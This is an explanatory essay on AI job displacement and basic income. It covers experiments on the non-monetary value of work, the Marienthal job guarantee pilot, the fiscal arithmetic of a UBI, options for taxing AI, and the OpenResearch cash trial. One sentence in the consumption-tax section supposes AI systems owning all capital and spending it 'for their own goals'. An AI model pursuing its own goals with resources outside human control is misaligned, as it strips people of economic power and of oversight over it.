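*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) separated the effects of work from those of pay in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal employment. One group worked about three days a week for two months, walking around their part of the camp and recording what their neighbours were doing. A second group received the same pay just for answering a weekly survey, and a control group received a small survey fee.

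The job raised an index of psychological wellbeing by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too small an effect to distinguish from zero. The job's effect on depression was almost as large as the difference before the trial between refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. After eight weeks, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week for no pay, and most of them would have chosen that over an easier task that paid about $2.50.

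This is strong evidence that a job can be worth more than its pay, but it gives less support to Jahoda's particular list. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the benefit came from meeting people or serving the community, and the job didn't change how workers spent the rest of their day. Workers did feel more valuable to their families, even though families in the cash group received just as much money, so it seems to matter to people that they earned the money.

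The trial may overstate how much an American accountant would miss working, apart from the pay. These refugees spent about eight waking hours a day on napping, sitting idle and other leisure, and only 11% had worked in the previous month. The job was also relatively pleasant, since it was outdoors and part-time, with an undemanding employer. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their result to other settings.

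### People who stop working in richer countries

For richer countries, researchers have to compare people who left work in different ways. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by four Google DeepMind researchers, combines evidence on unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, spouses who depend on a partner's income, and Gulf state citizens with government jobs.

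Unemployment does more harm than the fall in income can explain, and the harm grows the longer unemployment lasts. After plant closures in Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, the death rate of workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher in the first year and still 11% higher twenty years later. The effect on mood is less clear. Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but some research finds that they feel about as good during an average day, because they spend less time working and doing other things they dislike.

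Some of that dissatisfaction seems to come from being expected to have a job. In Germany, unemployed people grew more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and began to count as retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement age. These people gained a respectable reason for not working, but no structure, colleagues or purpose. A British study found that unemployment hurts people less when their partner or many people in their region are also out of work.

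Retirement shows that a long period without a job need not make people unhappy. More than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, and in one long-running study about 70% had little change in wellbeing when they retired. But the 20% to 30% who felt forced out did worse, even after researchers accounted for health and income. Retirement also appears to speed up cognitive decline. The pattern is similar among mothers at home. In one study, those who wanted a job had the poorest adjustment, worse than mothers who worked out of financial necessity and would rather have been at home.

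Most lottery winners keep working, though they can choose not to. In several American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% stayed in work after a win. The average prize in one of the American studies was $7.2 million in today's money. Many Swedish winners used the money to take unpaid leave or cut their hours. This suggests that people value work for more than the pay but would like to work somewhat less.

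Chan and colleagues say that none of these groups is a direct analogue for people whose jobs go to AI. They think today's unemployed, who are looking for work while most people around them have it, may be the worst case. But unemployed people can usually hope to return to a similar job, unlike someone whose occupation has disappeared. Most of the studies also come from societies that strongly expect adults to work. In one American poll that the review cites, 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

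How people feel after losing their jobs to AI depends on how many others lose theirs. If AI displaces one worker in ten, those workers will probably feel much as unemployed people do now, because most people will still have jobs. Under near-full automation, being out of work would be normal, and people might come to feel more like retirees.

Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material measures such as a UBI are "valuable but highly insufficient". The evidence supports "insufficient" for people who lose work against their will while others keep it. "Highly" is harder to justify, because they deliberately left out studies of basic income, and most of the unemployed people in their review had also lost money. A UBI might also reduce the harm in a way that unemployment benefit doesn't. Everyone would receive it, so taking it would not mark anyone out as a failure, although having no job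 still might.

### The job guarantee

If people need work as well as money, the obvious alternative to a basic income is a job guarantee, which would provide both. The guaranteed job would pay a fixed minimum wage, and people could leave it for a better one at any time.

The best test in a rich country was deliberately run in Marienthal, now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered work to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped to design the pilot and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). Participants trained for about eight weeks, then either took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. They earned at least the minimum wage for their occupation,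 around €1,500 a month in 2020. Nobody who was offered a job refused it, although there was no penalty for refusing.

Kasy and Lehner made three comparisons:

- **Early and late starters.** They paired 62 participants by age, sex, health, work history and other characteristics, and a random draw decided which member of each pair started four months earlier. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the early group had started work and the late group had only begun training.
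- **The town and a synthetic town.** They combined data from similar towns into a weighted average whose unemployment had followed Gramatneusiedl's for ten years. This shows whether the scheme harmed people who weren't in it.
- **Participants and unemployed people elsewhere.** They surveyed long-term unemployed people in three of those towns, who had no prospect of a guaranteed job.

In the first comparison, the early starters had €1,280 a month and the late starters €888. General wellbeing rose from 0.58 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kasy and Lehner also used a questionnaire based on Jahoda's theory, scored in the same way, with higher numbers always better:

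| Benefit of work | Late starters | Early starters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Social interaction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

Only about 20 people in each group answered these questions, and only the first two differences are clearly larger than chance would produce. The largest gain was in money, which is the one thing a UBI also provides. Recognition came next, which fits the German evidence about retirement. There was no clear effect on anxiety, depression or physical health. The main gains lasted into 2022. Even before their jobs began, the late starters rated their social status higher than unemployed people in the other towns did, so the promise of a job may have helped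 by itself. (Only about a third of the people contacted in those towns answered, though.)

The pilot cannot show whether the job or the extra income produced the benefits, because no group received the same money without the job. Kasy and Lehner argue that a €390 difference is unlikely to explain effects this large, since cash trials in rich countries have often found little change in wellbeing. That argument looks weaker now, because the same two economists report in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) that a German trial of €1,200 a month, which Kasy helped to run, brought large gains in mental health and sense of purpose. They now favour both a basic income for everyone and guaranteed jobs for people who have been out of work for a long time.

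### Objections to guaranteed jobs

Critics say guaranteed jobs would be made up, because someone would already be paying for the work if it were worth doing, and that people can tell when their work is pointless. But plenty of useful work has no paying customer. In Gramatneusiedl, participants helped elderly residents with everyday tasks, planned a cycle path and grew vegetables that anyone could pick for free. The refugees benefited from their job even though researchers had invented it. However, a study of the Gramatneusiedl pilot by sociologists at the University of Vienna concluded that the benefits depended on purposeful work that suited each person's health and circumstances. The pilot managed this for 112 eligible people over three and a half years. A national programme would have to do it for hundreds of thousands at once, and would probably do it worse.

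**A job guarantee costs a lot to run.** A UBI needs a list of people and a way to pay them, but a job guarantee also needs supervisors, tools, workplaces, trainers and social workers. The peer-reviewed version of the evaluation, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), estimates that the programme cost €237 per participant per month and raised participants' income by €102, much less than the early survey suggested. Giving participants the €237 would have raised their incomes by more than twice as much, so the guarantee is the better use of the money only if the other benefits of having a job are worth the remaining €135 or so a month. They could well be, at least for people who have been out of work for years, given how many refugees would work without pay.

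**The Austrian job guarantee did not noticeably displace ordinary jobs or discourage people from looking for them.** Both were risks, because a worker seven months into unemployment has less reason to search if a job is guaranteed at nine months, and a subsidised carpenter could take customers from an unsubsidised one. Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, with no sustained rise in short-term unemployment, and people who were not yet eligible found work faster than their counterparts in the synthetic town used for comparison. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2026) also found no displacement in another Austrian programme, where the gains came from people moving to new firms and industries. These results are reassuring for small schemes that serve people whom employers rarely hire, but they reveal little about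 a scheme for experienced office workers, who compete more directly with people in ordinary jobs.

**A job guarantee could become compulsory.** A government that offers everyone a job may decide that anyone who refuses one doesn't deserve support. The pilot avoided this by making the jobs voluntary, though participants could lose their benefits if they skipped the training. When Jahoda returned to Marienthal in late 1933, Austria's new authoritarian government was pushing the unemployed into a work service. She opposed the regime but supported the scheme, arguing that any work was better than resignation. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity gives the standard economic reply that if people can judge their own interests, adding a work requirement to a benefit can only leave them worse off. An offer of work avoids this problem as long as people who refuse it still have enough to live on, which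 a basic income would ensure.

### What would the jobs be if AI could do them?

A job guarantee is better suited to an economy with too few jobs than to one with too little need for human work. Ordinary employers in the Marienthal pilot hired six office clerks, an accounting clerk, a marketing assistant and a call centre agent, and AI can already do much of that work. The social enterprise's gardeners and carpenters are harder for AI to replace for now, because their work is physical and varies from place to place.

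Suppose AI lowers the market value of an hour of someone's work to $2 and the guaranteed wage is $15. The other $13 is a transfer that the person receives only for turning up. As AI improves, the guaranteed job becomes more like a basic income with compulsory attendance, plus the cost of supervision.

Supporters of guaranteed jobs can reply that people will still want some things from other people, whatever machines can do. An elderly man may prefer a visitor to a chatbot even if the chatbot is better informed. That is plausible for care, teaching, sport and the arts, but nobody knows how many jobs it would support. Supporters can also argue that a job can benefit the worker even when the output is worth little. Government employees in Arab countries report higher life satisfaction than private-sector employees, although their workloads are often light. Their better pay and security may explain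 the difference. Many young Gulf citizens have preferred to stay unemployed until a government job came up, so easy and well-paid guaranteed jobs could draw people away from work the economy still needs.

People might not feel they have earned their money if they know a machine could do their job for a fraction of the wage. The refugees knew that their job was temporary, but they had no reason to think it was unnecessary. No trial has tested guaranteed work that participants know is obsolete.

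### Meaning without paid work

People who look forward to a world after work are more optimistic. They say that a job is only one way to get structure, company and purpose, and that most people rely on it because they have to earn a living. If people didn't have to work to survive, they could raise children, play music, study or run a sports club. Many existing jobs are dull, and people who retire from physically demanding work with little autonomy often feel a greater sense of purpose afterward.

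Marienthal is a counterexample, because its people had unlimited free time and let their clubs decline. Poverty accounts for some of this. The workers' nursery school closed because it could no longer pay the teacher, and a basic income might have kept it open. But people also stopped reading library books, which was free, and weeding the park, which cost almost nothing. This shows that free time alone is not enough to keep people active. It doesn't prove that they would have done the same with a decent income, because money worries can exhaust people.

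The evidence on retirees is more encouraging. Volunteering is associated with better health, higher life satisfaction and a stronger sense of purpose. The benefits appear at about an hour a week, with little extra gain beyond two. Hobbies and arts activities are associated with better mental health or slower cognitive decline. Occasionally looking after grandchildren seems to help, but being their main carer tends to cause stress. Healthier and more sociable people are probably more likely to volunteer, which would make volunteering look more beneficial than it is. Retirees also usually have a career to look back on, so these findings may not apply to a 23-year-old who has never had a job.

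The refugees worked only about seven and a half hours a week, and that was also enough to make a difference. If a few hours of organised activity can supply much of what people miss, governments wouldn't have to choose between guaranteeing full-time jobs and giving people unconditional cash. They could pay a basic income and also fund clubs, adult education and part-time public work that people are free to join. The German cash trial offers some support, since recipients spent more time with friends and felt more purpose in life. But they mostly kept their jobs, so the trial doesn't show whether money can replace a working life.

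## What would it cost, and could taxes on AI pay for it?

The United States had 269.8 million residents aged 18 or over in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026). Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year, and including children would raise the cost to just over $4 trillion. The federal government collected $5.23 trillion in fiscal year 2025, so paying adults alone would take 62% of its revenue. It would also take about 11% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year), assuming a GDP of roughly $30 trillion. That GDP figure is calculated from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *12-Month Deficit Totals $1.7 Trillion, Debt Approaches 100% of GDP*, which puts the 2025 deficit at $1.78 trillion, or 5.9% of GDP.

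Borrowing $3.24 trillion every year isn't realistic. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that the deficit reached $2.0 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026. Adding the payment would bring it to more than $5 trillion, or around a sixth of GDP. Most of the money would therefore have to come from taxes, but taxpayers' net loss would be less than the amount raised, because most of them would also receive the payment.

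### Gross and net cost

Suppose a country has three people, who earn $0, $20,000 and $100,000. The government pays each of them $12,000 and taxes all earnings at 30%.

| Earnings | Payment | Tax | Gain or loss | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | +$6,000 | $26,000 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$18,000 | $82,000 |
| **$120,000** | **$36,000** | **$36,000** | **$0** | **$120,000** |

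Payments and taxes each total $36,000, which is the gross cost. But the two people with earnings get some or all of their own tax back, so the net cost is only the $18,000 that moves from the highest earner to the other two.

A negative income tax with the same guarantee and a 30% withdrawal rate would leave each person with the same income as the universal payment would. The first person receives $12,000 and the second $6,000. Payments stop once earnings reach $40,000, and the highest earner pays 30% of the $60,000 above that, or $18,000. Recorded government spending is $18,000 instead of $36,000, but nobody is better or worse off.

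Critics therefore overstate the burden on taxpayers when they put it at $3.24 trillion, but supporters can understate it by quoting only the net cost. The 30% tax in the example funds only the UBI. If schools, pensions and defence required another 30%, people would keep only 40 cents of each extra dollar of income.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) estimates that a single flat tax raising as much as all current American taxes, about a quarter of GDP, would have to be about 31% of personal income, or 37.5% on top of the price of everything people buy. By the same method, paying every adult $12,000 a year would add about 13 percentage points to the income tax or 16 to the consumption tax, if nobody changed their behaviour. With the income tax, adults with incomes below about $90,000 would come out ahead. That is the average income per adult, including investment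 income, pensions and employers' health contributions. Most adults would gain, because a few very high incomes pull the average above what most people have.

### When wages become profits

Suppose AI halves the highest wage in the three-person country, and the other $50,000 becomes profit for the owner of the AI. Earnings fall to $70,000, so the 30% tax on them raises $21,000, which is $15,000 short. To make up the gap from wages alone, the government would have to raise the rate to about 51%. But a 30% tax on the new profit would raise the missing $15,000.

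The gap closes because the example assumes that the whole lost wage becomes profit and that the same government taxes that profit at the same rate as wages. Neither is likely. If the AI costs $45,000 a year to run, it's still cheaper than the $50,000 of work it replaces, but only $5,000 of the lost wage becomes the owner's profit. Some of the other $45,000 may be taxable income for chipmakers and power companies, possibly in another country. Martin Ford raises a similar worry in Quartz, that AI may be able to replace office workers before it can make the economy grow much. In that case, unemployment would rise before there was money to deal with it.

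The US federal government gets most of its revenue by taxing people's incomes. Individual income and payroll taxes brought in $2.83 trillion, or 85%, of the $3.32 trillion it collected in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026*. Some of that was tax on investment income, but taxes withheld at source, mostly from pay, made up two thirds of all revenue.

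Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most a government could raise by taxing wages as AI takes over more of the work. As a share of output, the maximum is *L*/(1 + *εL*), where *L* is labour's share of output and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5 and labour's share is 60%, the maximum is 46% of output. If labour's share falls to 30%, the maximum is 26%, barely more than American governments now collect from all taxes combined, and raising that much would require an 87% tax on wages. That would leave almost nothing for a UBI. If AI made the economy several times larger, the tax might still raise more dollars than today, but the revenue would be a shrinking share of output.

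### Profits and capital gains

The obvious replacement is corporate tax, which companies pay on their profits. American companies pay an effective federal rate of about 14.5%, the figure used in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025). At that rate, the $50,000 profit in the example would yield $7,250, less than half the shortfall. A law passed in 2025 also gives businesses around $1.1 trillion in tax breaks over ten years. Corporate tax receipts fell in the first eight months of fiscal 2026 even though total federal revenue rose by 5%, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026).

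A company can also move profits on paper to a low-tax country by placing the rights to its AI model in a subsidiary there. Its other branches pay that subsidiary licence fees, which they deduct from their taxable profits. The leading AI developers don't yet have much profit to tax anyway. Wossnig (2026) notes in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that they run at a loss and that OpenAI does not expect to make money consistently until about 2029 or 2030.

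Capital gains tax, which people pay on the rise in value of their shares, could bring in money sooner, because investors bid up share prices years before the profits arrive. It would also fall on a small group. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient for American share ownership is above 0.9, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. But governments generally collect the tax only when the owner sells, and a rich owner can borrow against the shares instead of selling them. Receipts also collapse when the stock market does, which is likely to happen when many people are losing their jobs. A country without AI companies can tax its residents' gains on foreign shares, though few residents may own many.

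### Economic rent

Taxing profits may discourage investment, so economists often favour taxing only the profit beyond what was needed to attract investors. Suppose investors will put $100 into a data centre if they expect at least $8 a year, and it earns $30 a year. The other $22 is *economic rent*. A tax that takes half the rent leaves them with $19, so they still build. An 80% tax on the whole $30 would leave them with $6, which is less than the $8 they require, so they wouldn't build.

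A government can avoid guessing the $8 by letting companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately and then taxing everything the investment brings in. At a rate of 40%, the government in effect pays $40 of the $100 and takes 40% of the returns. If the data centre earns only the normal return, the government just gets a normal return on its $40, so it gains only when there is rent.

This works in theory, but Korinek and Lockwood point out that the government also has to share losses just as it shares gains, which is hard to arrange. Rent is also difficult to recognise after the fact. If ten laboratories each spend $10 billion, nine fail and the tenth makes $120 billion, the winner appears to have earned enormous rent. Yet the investors in all ten, as a group, made only 20%. A special tax on the winner could have stopped them from funding any of the laboratories.

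Land is easier to tax, since nobody can move it abroad or make less of it. Radio spectrum and satellite orbits are similar. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, so even a 100% tax on that income wouldn't cover half of a $12,000 UBI. Most of the rent from AI would probably come from market power, so it would again be hard to measure, and companies could book it elsewhere.

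### Tokens, chips and robots

Several American politicians and executives would rather tax AI directly. AI models process text in small chunks called *tokens*, and providers usually charge by the token. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a federal tax on each token. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wants a token tax to pay for a fund for workers. Gabriel Weinberg, of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests adding 10% to token charges. Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models.

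A fixed charge per token is a bad idea. Wossnig summarises the objections of the writer Dave Friedman, who points out that companies design their own tokens and could make them bigger to reduce the charge. Friedman also estimates that token prices fall roughly two-hundredfold a year. If a million tokens cost $10, a charge of $1 is a 10% tax. A year later they would cost five cents, and the charge would be twenty times the price. A tax on a percentage of revenue, as Weinberg and Amodei propose, avoids both problems.

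Who pays the tax also matters. If a drug company pays it on the AI it uses for research, new drugs cost more to develop. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt businesses and tax only sales to final consumers, as a value-added tax (VAT) effectively does. The government would still collect something from AI used in business, because customers would pay tax on the finished drug.

A *robot tax* or *compute tax* (a tax on the chips and data centres that run AI) falls on equipment, which is harder to hide than a licence fee, at least while it stays in the country. But officials would have to decide whether a dishwasher or a self-service till counts as a robot. These taxes also make productive machines more expensive, so Korinek and Lockwood would save them for an economy in which AI systems own most of the capital.

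Using a tax to slow automation conflicts with using it to pay for a UBI. In a simple example in *The AI Layoff Trap*, a tax of $54 per automated task leads the firm to keep its worker, so the tax raises nothing. A lower tax would raise money, but only because the firm would still lay the worker off.

A deeper disagreement is whether to tax software or hardware. In Growiec and colleagues' model, production needs both physical capital, such as chips, robots and buildings, and cognitive work, which people or AI can do. Once AI can do all the cognitive work, companies can copy it onto as many chips as they have, so hardware becomes the scarce input. Its owners end up with nearly all income, and the share going to AI software falls towards zero. In this model, a token tax does nothing to reduce inequality in the long run, but a UBI funded by taxes on capital does reduce it. Growiec and colleagues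 also discuss a proposal to cap the number of chips and robots, auction permits to build them and give the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find this harder to evade because they would pay before building anything.

Wossnig assumes almost the reverse, that the lasting profit is in software. Anyone can rent similar chips, so competition erodes the profit on hardware, while the owner of a leading model can keep charging more than it costs to run. Neither model has data to settle this, and a lot depends on how quickly competitors catch up. Wossnig notes that leading Chinese laboratories give away their strongest models. If free models are good enough, the markup on software disappears, and so does the revenue from taxing it, though customers benefit from lower prices. A government that doesn't know where the profit will end up would do better to tax unusually high profits wherever they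 appear than to choose between taxing tokens and taxing chips.

### Consumption

For an economy with little paid work, Korinek and Lockwood mainly recommend a tax on spending. If the rate stays constant, this works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. At a rate of 25%, someone who spends $125 gets $100 of goods, and the other $25 goes to the government, whether they earned the money last week or inherited it years ago. The tax sounds unfair because poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, but someone with $1 million in AI shares would also pay it when they spent that money. It doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same share whether people spend now or later.

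People receiving a UBI would pay the tax too. If a 16% tax raised prices by the full 16%, a $12,000 payment would buy what about $10,300 bought before. They would still be far better off than without the payment. Some people would avoid the tax by paying in cash, shopping abroad or doing more for themselves at home, and this avoidance would matter more at higher rates.

Very rich owners may also never spend most of what they make. Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case in which AI systems own all the capital and reinvest the proceeds or use them for their own goals, leaving no human spending to tax. The government then has to tax the capital itself, and taking more now leaves less to grow for later. Under simple assumptions, the best yearly rate depends only on how impatient people are and is about 4%. If $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year, the government takes $4.80. If people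 care more about having a steady income over time, the best rate at that pace of growth is about 11%. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that a government can still tax machines that own everything. Even well before machines own everything, a government that no longer relies on taxing its people's wages may have less reason to do what they want.

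### Countries that use AI but host no AI company

Most countries will buy AI from abroad. Suppose a bank in one of them replaces call-centre staff who earned $10 million a year with an American AI service that costs $3 million. At a tax rate of 20%, the government loses $2 million in tax on wages. It gets back $1.4 million in tax on the bank's extra $7 million of profit, if the bank doesn't pass the savings on to customers. A 10% levy on the $3 million sent abroad would raise another $300,000. The government would still be $300,000 short, while also having to support the staff who lost their jobs.

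A country whose call centres serve foreign customers is in a worse position. If an American bank cancels its contract and uses AI at home instead, the call centre wages and the tax on them disappear, and the country has no local profit or AI spending to tax. VAT could still raise money, but it would come from the country's own residents, who have just become poorer.

Wossnig simulates an economy like Britain's, with 2,000 households, foreign-owned AI and a growing share of work done by machines. The owner of the AI charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value that the cognitive half of the economy produces. About 13% of national output then leaves the country every year as licence fees. Ordinary corporate tax collects almost none of it, because the fees are deductible. Other taxes do better:

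| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Share of the country's capital owned abroad |
|---|---|---|
| None of the taxes below | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

The levy on AI revenue resembles Britain's existing 2% digital services tax. It applies to sales in the country, so a company can't avoid it by moving its servers. In this respect, countries that buy AI are better placed to tax it than the United States, because a US tax on American providers could push customers towards foreign ones.

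But companies can still change where they book the sale. In Wossnig's simulations, when a company does this aggressively, revenue from a combination of these taxes falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. If the company also responds by offering less AI in the country, output falls to about four fifths of its untaxed level, though higher tax rates still raise more money. Tax treaties usually cap taxes on licence fees well below 30%, and Britain's digital tax has already angered the United States.

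The size of the markup is an assumption, not an estimate. If it grew as AI became more essential, the licence fees could double to a quarter of output. The ownership figures assume that the foreign company spends its earnings on British assets, and they would be much lower if it sent the money home. On the central assumptions, the largest amount in the table is about half the cost of a UBI worth 11% of output, before counting any tax that recipients pay back.

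Poorer countries may find even this difficult. Nayebi argues that they need rules to tax payments as they leave the country, reports from AI companies on what they sell locally, and joint audits with other countries. A small country that acts alone risks losing access to the service. Growiec and colleagues note that full automation could require a UBI administered globally, but no institution has the power to tax AI companies in one country and pay people in another.

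### How productive would AI have to be?

Nayebi calculates how productive AI would have to make machines for taxes on automation to fund a UBI of 11% of GDP. Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks, that AI makes them more productive at those tasks, and that no new tasks appear for people. Running costs use up 60% of the income from automation, and the government gets a share of the rest. If that share is 14.5%, as with American corporate tax, machines would have to become about 5.6 times as productive as they were before AI. If the share were a third, they would have to become 3.2 times as productive.

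The problem with the first number is that it requires automation to earn more than all of GDP. The government would receive 14.5% of the 40% left after costs, or 5.8 cents of each dollar that automation earns. For the government to raise 11% of GDP this way, automation would have to earn 190% of GDP, which is impossible because its earnings are part of GDP. Even if AI became so good that automation earned all of GDP, the government would have to take at least 27.5% of what remains after costs to pay for the UBI. If it took a third, automation would still have to earn 83% of GDP, which means an economy where people do very little paid work.

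Some of the assumptions are too pessimistic. Running costs are income for chipmakers, power companies and their staff, and governments can tax that income too. The 11% is also a gross cost, which doesn't subtract what better-off recipients would pay back. A smaller payment is much easier to afford. At 5% of GDP, or about $470 a month for each American adult, Nayebi's threshold falls to 1.9 times if the government takes a third, and automation would have to earn 38% of GDP.

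In the model, better AI won't fund a UBI if the government keeps collecting as small a share of the profit as it does now. As in Wossnig's simulations, more competition lowers prices for users but leaves less profit to tax. Governments could also collect a share of the profit without taxing it, such as through a public wealth fund.

### Would higher prices cancel out the payment?

A UBI paid for by taxes doesn't create extra money that would push up prices in general. In the three-person country, total income was $120,000 both before and after the payments. So a common objection, that sellers will raise prices until everyone's extra $1,000 a month is worth nothing, is wrong for this kind of UBI.

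Printing the money would cause inflation, but the payment would still be worth something. If the government printed $36,000 and the country produced no more than before, people would have $156,000 to spend on $120,000 of goods, and prices would rise by 30%. The person with no earnings would have $12,000, which would buy what about $9,200 used to. The highest earner would have $112,000, which would buy what about $86,000 used to. Like a tax, inflation would shift buying power from the highest earner to the person with no earnings, but it would also reduce what people's cash savings could buy, and a government that printed more every year could lose control of prices.

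In a more serious version of the objection, moving money to people on low incomes raises total spending even when taxes cover the cost, because they spend more of each extra dollar than people on high incomes do. If some of them also work less, there are fewer goods to buy. A central bank can offset this by raising interest rates, though borrowers would then pay more. The risk is greatest while production still depends on most people working. If machines can easily produce more, extra spending mainly leads to extra production.

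Housing is different, because AI can't create more land in the middle of a city. If ten families want nine flats and each gets another $1,000 a month, there are still nine flats, and the landlords can charge more. AI could also push up rents without any UBI. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper with no real-world data, finds that automation can raise the rents on scarce assets when it frees up resources that people then spend on them. Someone living on a fixed payment might be able to afford plenty of software and tutoring but not a flat near their family.

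How much of a UBI landlords could take through higher rents depends on how easily builders can add homes. A UBI makes it easier to move somewhere cheaper, since the payment doesn't depend on living near a job. A tax on land values would recover part of any increase in rents without reducing the supply of land.

A basic income also has to rise over time. Linking it to consumer prices would protect what it buys, but recipients would fall further behind everyone else as the economy grew. Growiec and colleagues favour linking it to capital income, which would avoid this, but they expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases. The payment would also fall whenever profits did, including in a recession, when people would need it most.

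## What happened in trials that gave people monthly cash for a few years?

In the largest long-running American cash trial, employment rose about as much among people who got $1,000 a month as in a comparison group that got only $50. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that the share with a job rose from 58% to 72% in the first group between joining and the end of the trial, and from 59% to 74% in the second. Everyone had joined around the start of the pandemic, and people in both groups found jobs during the recovery, so the first group's increase doesn't show that the larger payments helped people find work.

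The comparison is trustworthy because researchers chose at random who got the larger payment. If people had chosen for themselves, those already planning to leave work for college might have been the most eager to take the money, and researchers couldn't have separated the effect of those plans from the effect of the cash. With random assignment, only luck can make the groups different at the start, and luck matters less as the groups get larger. But people dropping out can still bias the results. If people in the comparison group stop answering surveys once they find jobs, the recipients will seem to have done better by comparison than they really did.

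### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

The nonprofit OpenResearch organised the trial, and Sam Altman helped to fund it. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last revised January 2026) reports its effects on work. Separate papers cover health, spending, children and political attitudes.

The organisers wrote to households around Dallas and Chicago, offering "$50 or more" a month. They enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose household income was no more than three times the poverty line. They left out people who received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because the cash could have made them ineligible for that help. Two thirds of the participants were women and 57% had children at home. Average household income was $29,900, so an extra $1,000 a month raised it by about 40%.

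From November 2020 to October 2023, a randomly chosen third of the participants received $1,000 a month and the rest received $50. The small payment gave the comparison group a reason to stay in touch, and 96% of participants answered the last main survey. The researchers also had payroll reports that employers had filed with the state for many participants, and time diaries from a phone app.

| Outcome | Effect of getting $1,000 a month instead of $50 |
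|---|---|
| Share in work | −4.1 percentage points |
| Participant's working hours | −1.3 a week |
| Participant's and partner's hours together | −2.5 a week |
| Participant's income, leaving out the payment | −$1,800 a year |
| Household income, leaving out the payment | −$3,200 a year |
| Average spell out of work | +0.8 months, from 7.8 |
| Hourly wage | No clear change |
| Degrees completed | No clear change |
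| Businesses started | No clear change |

Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the comparison group. Their households earned about $3,200 a year less, or 28 cents less for each extra dollar, so they were about $8,200 a year better off. The $3,200 figure is adjusted, because answers to a single survey question implied a larger loss of $4,300.

Most recipients worked as much as they would have without the money, but a few stopped working. If 4.1 of every 100 people give up a 32-hour-a-week job, the average for all 100 falls by 1.3 hours a week, which equals the entire measured drop. One likely reason these people stopped working instead of cutting their hours is that low-paid jobs often have fixed hours. At the start, 44% of participants with jobs wanted to work more or fewer hours than they did.

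The size of the effect depends on the data. Surveys alone show employment falling by 2.3 percentage points and payroll records alone show 6.6, while the preferred estimate of 4.1 combines them. Payroll records cover only about two thirds of participants and miss gig and contract work, though the surveys show no sign that recipients moved into such work. OpenResearch's public summary, which is older than the latest revision, uses a survey figure of about 2 points, so people can correctly quote different numbers from the same trial.

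The gap in payroll employment also grew, from 3.7 percentage points after six quarters to 7.0 after eleven, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research that gives the trial its highest quality rating. Recipients began to look for work more actively as the last payment approached. After the payments stopped, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

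### Longer searches, but no better jobs

Recipients waited longer between jobs and were more likely to be looking for work, though they sent slightly fewer applications. Supporters of basic income hope that people who can afford to wait will find better jobs, but Vivalt and colleagues found no overall improvement across 35 features of people's work, including pay, benefits, stability, discrimination and how well it fitted around family life. They can rule out an average wage gain of more than about 60 cents an hour.

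Before the results came out, the researchers asked members of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of leading American economists, to predict them. The 43 who answered the questions about work were roughly right about the fall in employment, but wrongly expected wages to rise. They also expected enrolment in college and similar courses to rise by 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points, but the effect in the final year was 0.2 points.

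These results count against one of the better arguments for a UBI, at least for people on low incomes. An extra month of searching may not help them much if most of the jobs they can get pay about the same. A laid-off accountant has a wider range of jobs to choose from and might gain more by waiting, but nobody in this trial was over 40 when it began, and only a fifth had a bachelor's degree.

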